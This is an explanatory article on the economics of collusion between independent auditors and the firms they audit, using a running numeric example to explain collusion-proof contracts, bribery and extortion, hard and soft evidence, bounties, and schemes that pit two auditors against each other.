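# Collusion between independent auditors and the firms they audit

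## What the contract has to prevent

A firm knows things about itself that others depend on and cannot easily find out, such as whether its accounts are right, how much its plant emits, or whether its product is safe. The party that depends on this information is called the principal, and may be an owner, a regulator, an insurer or the public. The principal relies on an auditor to examine the firm and report. Collusion is an agreement between auditor and firm, spoken or tacit, to report something other than what the auditor found. Economists mostly treat it as a question of contract design. They assume that firm and auditor will make any private deal that leaves them both better off, and look for terms on which the principal can engage the auditor so that no such deal is worth making. Such terms are called "collusion-proof".

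Mookherjee (2009), in the survey *Incentives in Hierarchies*, credits the economist Jean Tirole with the field's starting point, the idea that an owner who hires a supervisor instead of watching the work in person risks collusion between the supervisor and the worker. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, saw the same three roles in many settings, such as investor, broker and firm, or government, defence department and contractor. He distinguished what the middle party (here, the auditor) observes, called the finding, from what it passes on, called the report. The two can differ only because the auditor can misreport.

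### A fault worth 100

Take a firm that may have a fault. The chance is 0.2. If the principal learns of the fault the firm loses 100, through a fine, a recall or lost customers, and this loss is its stake. The auditor's fee is 10. Events run in this order:

1. The principal sets the terms: a fee of 10, whatever the report says.
2. The auditor examines the firm and learns whether it has the fault. The firm already knows.
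3. The firm offers the auditor a side payment for a clean report.
4. The auditor reports.
5. The principal acts on the report. If it names the fault, the firm loses 100. If the auditor kept its side of a deal, the firm pays up.

The problem is that the principal fixes the auditor's fee before the firm makes its offer, and so cannot respond to that offer. Four times in five there is no fault for the auditor to conceal. When there is a fault, the firm gains from any payment below 100, and the auditor gains from any payment above zero because the fee is the same either way.

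*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) is about police and inspectors, but its arithmetic also applies to auditors. It assumes that a deal happens whenever both sides gain from it, at a price equal to the stake times the enforcer's bargaining power, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.7 in the paper's worked example. Here, the firm would pay the auditor 70 for its silence, seven times the fee. Averaged over all audits, with and without faults, the auditor would collect 14 in side payments, so it could charge the principal nothing and still earn more than an honest competitor.

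Models differ on who proposes the bribe. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, while in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999), the auditor makes it. The bribe can vary between 0 and 100 depending on who makes the offer, but no firm would pay more to hide a fault than the fault would cost it. A principal who wants to rule out every deal therefore has to plan for a bribe of 100, even though 70 is more likely.

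Tirole shows that a flat fee would be the cheapest way to get the truth from an auditor if hidden payments were impossible, because an auditor with a constant income has no reason to lie. The flat fee fails because the firm can secretly pay the auditor more.

Some collusive deals fail even if the principal does nothing. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a health inspector who takes a restaurant owner's money and then comes back for more. An owner who foresees this will not pay. The two sides may also misjudge each other, as when the inspector overestimates the owner's wealth and demands too much. The inspector can ease the owner's fear of repeated demands by handing over the evidence, agreeing never to gather it, or protecting a reputation for keeping such bargains. One implication for a contract designer is that an auditor who must lodge its raw evidence with someone else as it works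 can no longer credibly promise silence.

### Not looking, and inventing faults

Kofman and Lawarrée list two other ways a self-interested auditor can fail the principal. It may shirk, or it may frame the firm and blackmail it.

The contract first has to prevent shirking. An auditor that writes "no fault" without ever opening a file is right four times in five. If a proper examination would cost it 8, skipping the work lets it keep the whole fee of 10 instead of 2. A well-documented case comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court has since 1996 required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly 200 to 300 dollars. For most plants in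 the sample, this was well below the cost of sending a team three times a year, taking the readings and having a laboratory analyse them. The researchers infer that the auditors often did not take all the readings.

Such a report looks the same as one from an auditor that found the fault and took a bribe to stay silent, but the remedies differ. An auditor without a finding has no bribe to refuse, so the principal has to make looking worthwhile. A bonus for reported faults pays out only one time in five, so it must be at least 40 to cover 8 of work. The prospect of a bribe can also get an auditor to look, since it is worth 14 on average, more than the 8 of work. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) combine effort and bribery in one model of a pollution inspector and conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage inspection and that society should eliminate it.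 They also find that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution, so the two problems interact.

Much of the theory of collusion leaves out shirking. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the auditor learns the truth without effort, and Baliga's model doesn't require effort from the supervisor either. This is a reasonable way to isolate collusion, but it means that a contract can be collusion-proof in the theorists' sense and still pay for an audit that nobody carried out.

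In extortion, the firm is sound, and the auditor threatens to report a fault unless the firm pays. A sound firm would also pay up to 100 to prevent this, and four firms in five are sound. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, define bribery as a payment for a misreport that helps the firm, and extortion as a payment made under threat of a misreport that hurts it. If the threat fails and the auditor carries it out, this is framing. A principal who uncovers a payment does not yet know whether it was bribery or extortion, because the money goes from firm to auditor in both cases. Knowing who proposed the payment does not settle this, because where corruption is endemic, a firm that makes the first offer may well be a victim.

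Bribery and extortion both weaken the firm's reason to avoid faults. Bribery lowers the expected cost of an offence, while extortion raises the expected cost of behaving well. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is 10,000 and the chance of detection is 0.11, so an offence costs 1,100 on average. If offenders pay a bribe of 7,000 instead of the fine, the average falls to 770. If innocent people also face a 0.033 chance of having to pay 7,000, behaving well costs them 231 on average. Offending then costs only 539 more than behaving well, less than half the original difference of 1,100.

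A reward for reporting faults that is large enough to outweigh a bribe can also encourage extortion, because it gives auditors a reason to invent faults if they can. Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, point to medieval tax farming, in which collectors had a strong incentive to report income in full but took bribes from citizens by threatening to report more income than the citizens had. They suggest adjusting the fines as well as the inspectors' pay, which in the example means changing the stake itself.

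Two analyses of how hard to fight extortion conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Khalil and colleagues ask how to set pay so that extortion does not arise, and they hold that the principal should never tolerate it, though it may sometimes tolerate bribery. Polinsky and Shavell ask whether the state should fine extortion when it does occur. They hold that it should not, because they worry that the fine would either fall on victims who paid or push enforcers from threatening to frame people to framing them.

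### Hard and soft evidence

How much a principal has to worry about collusion depends on whether the auditor's evidence is hard or soft. Baliga describes hard evidence as "verifiable but hideable", meaning that an auditor who has it can reveal or hide it but cannot fabricate it. Soft evidence is a claim that nobody else can confirm or refute. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard evidence and a subjective assessment as an example of soft evidence.

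The threat of extortion is mostly empty when evidence is hard, because the auditor cannot forge a fault. The worst it can do to a sound firm is withhold proof of soundness and report that the examination was inconclusive. Because the principal pays no reward for an inconclusive report, as Khalil and colleagues point out, the firm can refuse the demand and expect the auditor not to follow through.

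An auditor may be unable to forge evidence alone but able to do so with the firm's help. A police officer, for example, cannot easily turn a drunk driver's blood sample into a clean one, but the officer and the driver together can swap it. To prevent such joint forgeries, the principal has to pay the auditor something for admitting that it found nothing conclusive. But that payment also rewards an auditor for withholding proof that a firm is sound, which makes the threat to withhold it credible.

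| Evidence | What the auditor can report if there is a fault | What it can report if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The fault, or "nothing conclusive" | Proof of soundness if it has any, or "nothing conclusive" |
| Hard for the auditor alone, soft with the firm's help | The fault, "nothing conclusive", or a clean result forged with the firm | Proof of soundness if it has any, or "nothing conclusive" |
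| Soft | Anything | Anything |

Experimental results are not always hard information. Baliga retells a case from Melville Dalton's 1959 study of an American plant, where a chemical solution was about triple its proper strength and flowed at double the expected rate. The plant's chemists sampled it every day but reported that every point met the laboratory ideal. Whether a measurement is hard depends on who handled the sample and whether an outsider can repeat the measurement.

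### Payment without money

Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money, because a principal who learns of a payment in money can use it as evidence. He notes that defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with and take the blame for the officials' failures. Even a visible favour proves little, since the contractor can always say that it hired the official for his talent. Because no court will enforce such a bargain, it usually depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other again.

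The prospect of future work is enough to induce an auditor to collude. In Gujarat, the plant chose and paid the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues see the auditor's wish to keep the client as a motive to shade reports. In the example, an honest audit leaves the auditor a profit of 2 a year, so ten more years of business are worth 20. That is small next to a stake of 100, but an auditor on a flat fee earns nothing extra for reporting honestly. The firm gives up nothing by offering the work, because it needs an audit every year anyway.

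Baliga assumes that the auditor receives at most one unit for every unit the firm gives up, and often less, because secret transfers are wasteful. If 40% is lost, a firm that spends its whole stake of 100 can deliver only 60, which makes the principal's task easier. Payment in kind may break this assumption. A renewed contract, a job that the firm had to fill anyway, or access to internal systems (which outside evaluators of AI models need for their work) can cost the firm almost nothing and be worth a lot to the auditor. Because the stake limits only what the firm will sacrifice, the auditor may receive more than 100, and a reward of 100 may then be too small.

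Tirole advises keeping relationships short by using outside consultants and moving staff between posts. The Gujarat scheme also limited relationships, barring audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Regulators, auditors and plants nonetheless all told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information. Rotation probably does little when the audited firms still choose their auditors. An auditor that reports one plant may lose business from others that hear of it, much as Polinsky and Shavell's inspector keeps corrupt promises to attract future customers.

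### What the principal cannot see

A contract can tie pay only to what the principal observes, so its designer has to ask whether the principal can observe the auditors' findings, the side deal, and the reports themselves.

The findings are always hidden, since otherwise no audit would be needed. If nothing else were hidden, the flat fee of 10 would be enough, provided the auditor looked.

Usually the side deal is hidden as well, and most of the theory deals with this case. The auditor's pay then has to depend on what it reports. With a single auditor, the principal can pay more for a reported fault than the firm would pay to hide it. With two, the principal can check each auditor's report against the other's. If all the auditors might join in one deal, the terms have to make that deal unprofitable too. None of this works well while the firm can still reward the auditor through renewals,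 so these measures also include taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the firm. Soft evidence makes collusion harder to prevent because the principal can read the report but can't verify it. Baliga's solution is to ask the firm for a report too and pay neither party when the two reports disagree.

The principal may also not see the auditor's report. Tirole assumes that everyone sees it, and in Gujarat the regulator received each report directly. Elsewhere an auditor may file with another body, a lead auditor may merge several reports into one, or the firm may edit the text before the principal gets it. Mookherjee surveys organisations in which the owner deals only with a manager and the manager deals with everyone else, so the owner learns what the manager chooses to pass on. A bonus for reporting the fault is useless in these cases, because the principal cannot tell an auditor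 that reported it from one that kept quiet. If the firm controls the text, it can delete the finding and save its 100 without bribing anybody. The principal has to tie pay to something else that it can see, such as a back-check (a second examination of the same matter) or a fault that comes to light later, and it has to obtain the unedited report directly where it can.

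## Paying one auditor enough to refuse

If the principal reads the auditor's report directly and only the side deal is hidden, the principal has to raise the auditor's pay for reporting a fault until no offer from the firm can match it.

Economists still start from the model of this problem that Tirole published in 1986. In Mookherjee's account, an agent learns whether conditions are good or bad and then decides how hard to work. The principal sees the revenue but neither the conditions nor the effort. In good conditions, the agent could therefore slack off, deliver the revenue the principal expects in bad conditions, and blame the conditions. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the agent extra, which economists call a rent. A supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence of the conditions. With proof that they are good, the principal can stop paying the rent, so the agent will pay the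 supervisor up to the full rent to hide it. In an audit, the firm is the agent, the fault corresponds to good conditions, and the stake is the rent.

The agent in this model knows exactly what evidence the supervisor holds. The two can sign a binding side contract at no cost and keep it hidden from the principal. Mookherjee points out that they then behave like a single player with a single income. These assumptions make collusion easier than it is in practice, where courts don't enforce such bargains, but terms that withstand a perfect side contract should also withstand imperfect ones.

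### The size of the reward

Let L be the stake and k the share of a side payment that survives the transfer from firm to auditor. The firm offers at most L, so silence brings the auditor at most k × L on top of its pay for a clean report. No offer can succeed if

pay for reporting the fault − pay for a clean report ≥ k × L

With a stake of 100 and no loss in transfer, the gap between the two payments has to be 100. At exactly 100 the auditor is indifferent between colluding and telling the truth, and the models assume that it tells the truth, but a cautious principal would set the gap at 101. If a fifth of the money is lost in transfer, a gap of 80 is enough.

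The share k is hard to know. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) credits this way of modelling the loss to a later paper by Tirole (1992), and argues that the loss depends on the stake and on the colluders' attitudes to risk. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, 2005) also links it to the supervisor's dislike of risk. So a principal who has seen small favours lose half their value in transfer can't assume that a payment of 100 would also lose half. Planning for k = 1 seems a sensible default, though payment in kind can push k above 1.

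The principal pays the reward in one audit out of five, which adds 20 to the average cost of an audit, or 16 if a fifth is lost. If it also keeps paying the fee of 10, it spends 30 on average, three times as much as before. But it can lower the fee, because only the gap between the two payments matters. An auditor that cares only about its average income would accept a fee of −10, meaning it would pay 10 for the job and collect 100 whenever it reported a fault. Its average income would still be 10, so the principal would have ended collusion at no extra cost. Mookherjee describes this as selling the firm to the supervisor.

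Few auditors would sign such a contract, since they would lose money four times in five. Ignoring the cost of the work, an auditor whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its pay would need about 2 for a clean report and 102 for reporting a fault to be as satisfied as with a guaranteed 10. Those payments average 22, and the extra 12 is a risk premium. Some auditors may also be unable to pay anything up front. Khalil and colleagues rule out negative pay in their model.

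| Terms | Pay for a clean report | Pay for reporting the fault | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee (faults stay hidden) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fee of 10 plus a reward of 100 | 10 | 110 | 30 |
| Fee of 10 plus a reward of 80 (a fifth lost in transfer) | 10 | 90 | 26 |
| Reward of 100 and no fee | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Auditor dislikes risk | 2 | 102 | 22 |
| Auditor ignores risk and pays for the job | −10 | 90 | 10 |

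An auditor that refuses to bear any risk can't work for a reward. Mookherjee notes that it may still be worth hiring, because it can prove when conditions are bad, and the agent wants the principal to see that proof. Similarly, an auditor on a flat fee can still prove that a firm is sound, as long as the auditor and the firm can't forge the proof together. Such an auditor helps sound firms show they are sound more than it detects bad ones, and the principal has to treat a report of "nothing conclusive" with suspicion.

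A reward of 100 is more than the 40 needed to make looking worthwhile, so the money that stops bribery also pays for the work. However, the firm may make its offer before the work starts. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include deals in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. In the example, only a firm with a fault has reason to offer this, so the auditor can guess what it would find. Looking would earn the auditor 92, the reward of 100 minus 8 for the work, and a faulty firm would willingly pay 95 to avoid it. To prevent this deal, the principal has to raise the reward to 108. Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the principal can ignore such early deals when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This fits the example, where the extra 8 is the cost of looking.

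### Why the principal need not leave room for deals

Under Tirole's collusion-proofness principle, the principal cannot do better by paying the auditor less and letting some side deals happen. Whatever it can achieve with terms that allow side deals, it can achieve equally well with terms that prevent them.

Suppose the 100 is a fine that the principal collects, and the auditor earns a flat 10. A firm with a fault pays the auditor 70 for a clean report. The firm loses 70, the auditor ends up with 80, and the principal spends 10. Now suppose the principal cuts the fine to 70 and pays the auditor 80 for reporting a fault and 10 for a clean report. A bribe is no longer worth making, because the auditor would lose 70 by hiding the fault and the firm would save only 70. The auditor reports the fault. The firm again loses 70, the auditor again ends up with 80, and the principal again spends 10,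 since it collects 70 and pays out 80. The money that was a bribe now passes through the principal, which also learns of the fault. If a fifth of the bribe used to be lost in transfer, the principal can keep that 14.

The argument works only if the principal can predict which deal the firm and auditor would strike, which requires knowing the stake, the loss in transfer and how corruptible the auditor is. The principal also has to control both the firm's penalty and the auditor's pay, and it can't cut a penalty to 70 if the penalty is the loss of customers. Finally, it has to pay the promised reward once the report is in, when it would rather not. Khalil and colleagues list models in which tolerating bribery is optimal and trace many of them to failures of such conditions, where the principal doesn't know the auditor's type, can't see its effort, or can't commit to the contract.

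### Making less depend on the report

In Mookherjee's account, Tirole's best contract pays the supervisor for evidence and also shrinks the agent's rent, so there is less to hide. Cutting the fine from 100 to 50 would halve the reward the principal must pay. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find the same effect in a model of shareholders, an auditor and a manager. A heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, which raises the cost of preventing collusion. They conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable, even if punishments have no upper limit.

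A smaller stake makes the firm more careless. Suppose a precaution costs the firm 10 and lowers the chance of a fault from 0.35 to 0.2. With a stake of 100, the precaution saves the firm 15 on average, so the firm takes it. With a stake of 50, it saves only 7.5, so the firm drops it. The principal then pays the smaller reward more often, at an average of 17.5 per audit instead of 20. This saves the principal 2.5 per audit but leads to 15 more faults per hundred firms on average.

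Tirole (1985) thought that organisations accept this trade all the time. He expected them to limit how much a supervisor can help any one subordinate, because they fear collusion. A foreman who divides a fixed bonus among his workers can't be generous to all of them, and neither can a teacher whose grades people compare with her average, though both can still favour a few. Tirole also saw bureaucratic rules as a defence, since an official with no discretion has no favours to sell. For an auditor, such rules would mean fixed thresholds and prescribed tests, which are harder to bend but worse at catching unforeseen faults.

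### Where the money goes

With k = 1, the principal takes 100 from the firm and pays all of it to the auditor. If the firm's loss is a recall or lost sales, the principal receives nothing and has to pay the auditor from other funds. Either way, the audit makes the principal no money. Its value is in what the principal learns and in the care a firm takes when it expects to lose 100.

The auditor can undermine that care by handing the reward back to the firm. Suppose that, before the firm decides about the precaution, it pays the auditor 25 in return for a promise to report any fault truthfully and refund the 100. The firm then drops the precaution, which saves it 10, and no longer has to worry about the fine, which used to cost it 20 on average. The auditor gives up rewards worth 20. Each side is 5 better off and every report is true, but the firm has stopped trying to avoid faults. The contract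 fails even though it meets the condition for the reward. Tirole's 1985 paper describes an extreme case, in which the two can agree on hidden transfers before the agent works and the principal observes only that the goods arrived. No level of pay then makes the supervisor useful, and the principal does better without one. Naming the auditor only after the firm has made its main safety decisions should make refunds harder to arrange.

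A larger reward also makes it more tempting to invent faults. An auditor that can fabricate evidence would report five faults in five audits, and the average cost would rise from 30 to 110. A sound firm couldn't pay the auditor not to report a false fault, because it would have to offer more than the reward and has only 100 to lose. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a police officer who earns a reward for each driver caught running a red light. They cite a study in which red-light cameras helped prevent traffic stops made for extortion.

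The bounty therefore suits faults that the auditor has to prove with evidence it can't make up. When the finding is more a matter of judgement, the bounty discourages the auditor from hiding real faults but encourages it to report false ones. This is one reason to respect the accounting profession's bans on fees that depend on the result, though such bans also rule out bounties, the direct remedy for bribery.

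An auditor whose reward doesn't depend on its report gains nothing by inventing a fault. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes that government limit the number of auditors so that each earns excess profits, and revoke the licence of any auditor caught abetting tax evasion. In the example, if a bribed auditor has a one in four chance of being caught, its licence must be worth at least 400 to outweigh a bribe of 100. An auditor with one client and ten years ahead of it would need a profit of 40 a year, which is twice the average cost of the bounty. The scheme needs a real chance of exposure, which a second auditor could provide.

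### When tolerating some collusion is cheaper

In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) study a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop bribery, the principal has to reward all auditors for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If the principal pays no reward, the dishonest auditors sell clean reports, which weakens deterrence.

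Whether to reward reporting or tolerate some collusion depends on how many auditors are dishonest and how much a hidden fault costs. Suppose each hidden fault costs the principal 300. A reward of 100 for every reported fault costs 20 per audit. With a flat fee and one dishonest auditor in ten, two faults stay hidden in every hundred audits, which costs 6 per audit, so toleration is cheaper. If half the auditors are dishonest, hidden faults cost 30 per audit and the reward is cheaper. The two policies cost the same when one auditor in three is dishonest.

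The share of dishonest auditors is unlikely to stay fixed, though, because they can charge lower fees than honest ones. Where auditors compete on price, collusion that a principal tolerates because it is rare may soon become common.

Khalil and colleagues give another reason to tolerate bribery. In their model, the principal should prevent bribery when evidence is hard, but may do better to allow it when the auditor and firm can forge evidence together. The extra payment needed to prevent such forgeries also makes extortion credible. Allowing some bribes is the lesser evil because a bribe still punishes a firm that misbehaved, costing it 70 instead of 100 in the example. The principal therefore benefits when the firm bargains weakly, since the firm then pays a bribe closer to the fine and the reward can be smaller.

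The principal in that model wants only to get the agent to work as cheaply as possible and uses the report only to set pay, so burying a finding does no further harm. The argument for tolerating collusion is much weaker if the principal needs the report to decide whether to recall a product, because a bribe of 70 then hurts the firm and leaves the fault uncorrected.

Auditors also make honest mistakes, and a side deal can correct one. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, model a supervisor who assesses two people working as a team, such as researchers developing a drug. The supervisor is either accurate or produces a random result. Under collusion-proof terms, someone who worked hard can lose pay because of a false adverse finding, so the principal has to compensate for this risk in advance (2020 version). If the principal allows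 side deals, that worker can pay to have the finding corrected. The best contract that allows side deals still blocks one among all three people. When both workers receive an adverse finding, the principal treats it as an obvious error and pays them as if both had passed. Side deals then matter only when the supervisor faults one worker and clears the other.

Che and colleagues find that this contract is best when the supervisor's accuracy is intermediate. A very unreliable supervisor isn't worth using, and collusion-proof terms are better with a very reliable one. Collusion-proof terms are also best when there is only a single agent, so the result gives little support to tolerating deals between one auditor and one firm. The running example suggests why. If the auditor catches every real fault and wrongly faults a tenth of sound firms, a hundred audits produce 20 correct adverse findings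 and 8 false ones, and the same side payment suppresses the correct findings along with the false ones.

Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, extends the standard model so that the principal and the supervisor can also collude, and finds that a firm exposed to both kinds of collusion should deter both rather than tolerate either. An auditor open to offers from the firm may well be open to offers from the principal too, such as an owner who wants a reason to withhold a payment.

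## Using a second auditor as a check

A bounty of 100 keeps one auditor honest, but it gives the auditor everything the firm loses. The principal could instead leave the fee alone and send a second auditor to check the report. The second auditor might take bribes too, and adding a third to watch the second would only repeat the problem. Kofman and Lawarrée argue in their 1996 paper on the prisoner's dilemma that two are enough, because two auditors who examine the same firm can police each other.

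### A reward for contradicting a false report

Their contract works like this:

1. The principal sends two auditors to the firm at the same time, each on a flat fee.
2. Both learn whether the firm has a fault, and both obtain hard evidence of it.
3. The firm offers each auditor a bribe for a clean report.
4. The auditors report at the same time, without consulting each other.
5. If the reports agree, each auditor gets its fee and nothing more. If they disagree, the auditor with evidence of the fault earns a reward R, and the other suffers a penalty P.

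The reward is narrower than a bounty because an auditor earns it only by exposing a colleague's false report. Two auditors who both report the fault get nothing extra. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest that the penalty could be anything from loss of face to imprisonment, and they observe that a supervisor caught taking a bribe usually suffers far more than the bribe was worth.

In the table, b is the bribe to each auditor, and all amounts exclude the fee. Auditor 1's amount is listed first. An auditor that hides the fault keeps its bribe even if the other auditor reports the fault, because it delivered the clean report it was bribed to give. The last two columns use a stake of 100 and set R and P at 60.

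| What the auditors do | General case | Bribes of 50 and 50 | Bribes of 70 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the fault | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 reports, 2 hides | R and b − P | 60 and −10 | 60 and −30 |
| 1 hides, 2 reports | b − P and R | −10 and 60 | 10 and 60 |
| Both hide | b and b | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 |

If the firm offers both auditors the same bribe b, it can offer each at most 50, because it won't spend more than its stake of 100 on the two bribes together. If auditor 1 expects auditor 2 to report the fault, reporting brings it 0 and hiding the fault brings b minus the penalty P, so it reports as long as P is at least b. If it expects auditor 2 to hide the fault, reporting brings the reward R and hiding brings b, so it reports as long as R is above b. A reward and penalty above 50, such as 60, meet both conditions, so each auditor does better by reporting whatever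 the other does, even though both would earn more if both hid the fault.

The reward and the penalty have different effects. With a penalty of 60 and no reward, a bribe of 1 each can be enough, because an auditor that expects its colleague to hide the fault risks no penalty by hiding it too and gains nothing by reporting it. Adding a reward of 40 doesn't fix this, since a bribe of 50 is still worth more. With a reward of 60 and no penalty, an auditor that expects its colleague to report would take the bribe of 50 and let the colleague contradict it. The principal then learns of the fault but pays 60, and if the auditors misjudge each other, they may both hide it. Many real arrangements threaten auditors with sanctions but offer no reward to one that reports a fault its colleague hides. On this analysis, a reward alone would work better than a penalty alone.

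### Uneven bribes

Kofman and Lawarrée work out only the case of equal bribes, but a firm might try to secure one auditor's silence by offering it a larger bribe. With bribes of 70 and 30, auditor 1 hides the fault whatever auditor 2 does, because 70 more than covers the penalty. Auditor 2 would have to give up a reward of 60 for a bribe of 30, so it reports. The firm loses its stake of 100 plus the 70 it paid to auditor 1, and would have been better off offering no bribes.

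No other split helps the firm. To keep both auditors quiet, it has to pay each of them at least R, for a total of 120, but it has only 100 to save. If two bribes add up to 100, at least one is 50 or less, and the auditor who gets that one will talk. The reward therefore has to exceed half the stake.

The size of the penalty matters less for getting the fault reported, but it determines whether both reports are true. To make auditor 1 honest as well, the principal must set the penalty above the largest bribe one auditor could receive, which is the whole stake. If honest auditors never miss a fault, raising the penalty from 60 to 101 seems to have no downside, because they never incur it.

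These terms also give the auditors a reason to do the work, though Kofman and Lawarrée don't claim this. Suppose again that a proper examination costs 8. If one auditor skips it and the other doesn't, the one that skips it has a one in five chance of a penalty of 60, an average loss of 12. If the other auditor skips it too, examining the firm brings a one in five chance of a reward of 60, an average gain of 12. In both cases, the 12 exceeds the cost of the examination. The terms work even if the firm offers a bribe before the work begins, because a bribe of 50 plus the 8 saved comes to 58, which is less than 60.

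### What the second auditor costs

If both auditors are honest, the principal pays two fees of 10 and no reward, so an audit costs 20. Using one auditor with the same fee and a possible bounty of 100 costs 30 on average.

The comparison slightly favors the second auditor. A single auditor who would work for the bounty alone also costs 20, and one who dislikes risk costs 22. Two auditors on flat fees bear no such risk if they are honest, and they have no bounty to refund to the firm. The principal should set the penalty at least as high as the reward, because otherwise the two auditors could gain by staging a disagreement in which one lies so that the other can collect the reward.

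The saving also depends on how often firms have faults and how much an audit costs. In the example, the second auditor replaces an average bounty of 20 with a fee of 10. If only one firm in twenty had a fault, the bounty would average 5, and the second auditor would cost more. The second auditor would also cost more if the fault rate were unchanged but a competent audit cost 30. Duplication therefore suits cheap audits of firms that often have something to hide. For a long specialist examination of a firm that is probably sound, a bounty costs less, though it still has the problems of risk and invented faults.

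Kofman and Lawarrée say arrangements like theirs are not more common because doubling the number of inspectors or tax auditors is expensive. They then look for a way to get the same honesty by using a second auditor only some of the time.

### Why a random second audit can fail

In the cheaper version, the auditors work one after the other. If the first auditor reports the fault, the process ends. If it gives the firm a clean report, the principal sends a second auditor with some probability, say one half. The firm sees who comes and when, and can offer each auditor a bribe. If the second auditor reports a fault, it collects the reward, the first auditor suffers the penalty, and the firm loses both its stake and the bribe it already paid.

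Four reports in five are honestly clean, so the principal pays for a second audit two times in five, and the average cost falls from 20 to 14. It seems natural that a bigger penalty should make up for the lower frequency. Take a penalty of 240. An auditor that expects every colleague to be honest then faces an expected penalty of 120, more than any bribe the firm could offer. And let the reward be 96, almost the whole stake. (Kofman and Lawarrée don't allow it to go above the stake, because the firm and an auditor could then profit by arranging an exposure and sharing the proceeds.)

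Even these terms don't rule out collusion if the auditors expect each other to be corrupt. The outcome depends on whether an auditor knows if it is the first or the second.

Suppose the principal never tells auditors whether they are first or second. A firm that bribes every auditor gets one first visit and, half the time, a second, so an auditor at such a firm has a one-third chance of being second. An auditor that reports the fault earns 96 if it is second and nothing if it is first, because then there is no false report to expose. Reporting is therefore worth 32 on average, and a bribe just above 32 is enough to keep the auditor silent. The firm pays this bribe one and a half times on average, so it spends about 48 to save 100.

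The penalty doesn't appear in that calculation, so an auditor who is sure that the next one will take the money would ignore it whether it was 240 or 24 million. In general, let q be the probability of a second audit and L the stake. An auditor wants at least R × q/(1 + q), and the firm can afford up to L/(1 + q). The principal can price the firm out only if q × R is greater than L, which is impossible when q is at most 1 and R is at most L.

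This also explains why sending the auditors together is better than sending them in turn, even if the second one always comes. An auditor who refuses to collude is sure to have a lie to expose when both report together, but the first to report has none when they report in turn. With a reward of 60, auditors who report together would each hold out for a bribe of 60, while auditors who report in turn and don't know their place in the order would settle for about 30 each.

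Now suppose the principal always tells them. The second auditor knows that the first one lied and demands 96 to stay quiet. The firm will pay this, because it would otherwise lose 100. The first auditor anticipates this, so it expects no exposure and will take a bribe of 1, which brings the firm's total spending to at most 97. Only a reward above the 100 at stake would prevent the bribery.

If the principal doesn't tell the auditors who is first and who is second, the firm might also want to tell them, but the auditors shouldn't believe it. An auditor who thinks it may be first is cheaper to bribe than one who knows it is second, so the firm would always tell the second auditor that it was first.

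Kofman and Lawarrée don't rule out honesty when nobody knows their position, since an auditor who expects honest colleagues has good reason to be honest. But they expect collusion, because it leaves the firm and both auditors better off. They also call the failure a knife-edge result that would disappear if the reward could exceed the stake. The penalty alone doesn't make a random second audit work, because it deters only auditors who already believe that someone will turn them in.

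### Telling the second auditor only sometimes

One solution is to ensure that some second auditors will turn the first one in, without letting the firm know which ones. After a clean report and a decision to send a second auditor, the principal tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the principal tells the second auditor that it is second, and if it lands tails, the principal says nothing. The principal never tells the first auditor anything, and the firm doesn't learn the result of the toss.

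The firm has three ways to bribe, and all of them lose money when the reward is 96 and the penalty is 240.

It could pay everyone 96, which satisfies even an informed second auditor. There are 1.5 visits on average, so the average cost is 144.

When everybody knows their position, the firm pays a small bribe to the first auditor and 96 to the second. When the second auditor may not know that it is second, this plan isn't believable, because the firm would rather try the small bribe again. Half the time the second auditor doesn't know its position and accepts. The other half it refuses and the firm loses 100. That gamble costs a little over 50 on average, which is less than 96. The first auditor foresees that the firm will take the gamble and that the second auditor may well expose it, so it turns down the small bribe. The plan becomes believable only if the first bribe is at least 92. At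 92, the gamble costs as much as paying the 96, and the firm spends 140 on average.

Finally, the firm could offer every auditor the same moderate bribe and accept that an informed second auditor will refuse it. There is a one in four chance that a second auditor comes and knows its position. An auditor who has heard nothing now has a 0.8 probability of being first, because an informed second auditor would know it was second. If it reports, it has a 0.2 chance of winning 96, for an expected gain of 19.2. If it accepts, it faces the penalty of 240 with probability 0.8 × 0.25, for an expected loss of 48. It will therefore want a bribe of at least 67.2. The firm now saves its stake only three times in four and pays the bribe 1.25 times on average, so it can afford a bribe of at most 60, and no bribe is acceptable to both sides.

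With the coin, the penalty again affects the calculation. In this version, people only have to believe that an informed second auditor prefers 96 to 60, not that other auditors are honest.

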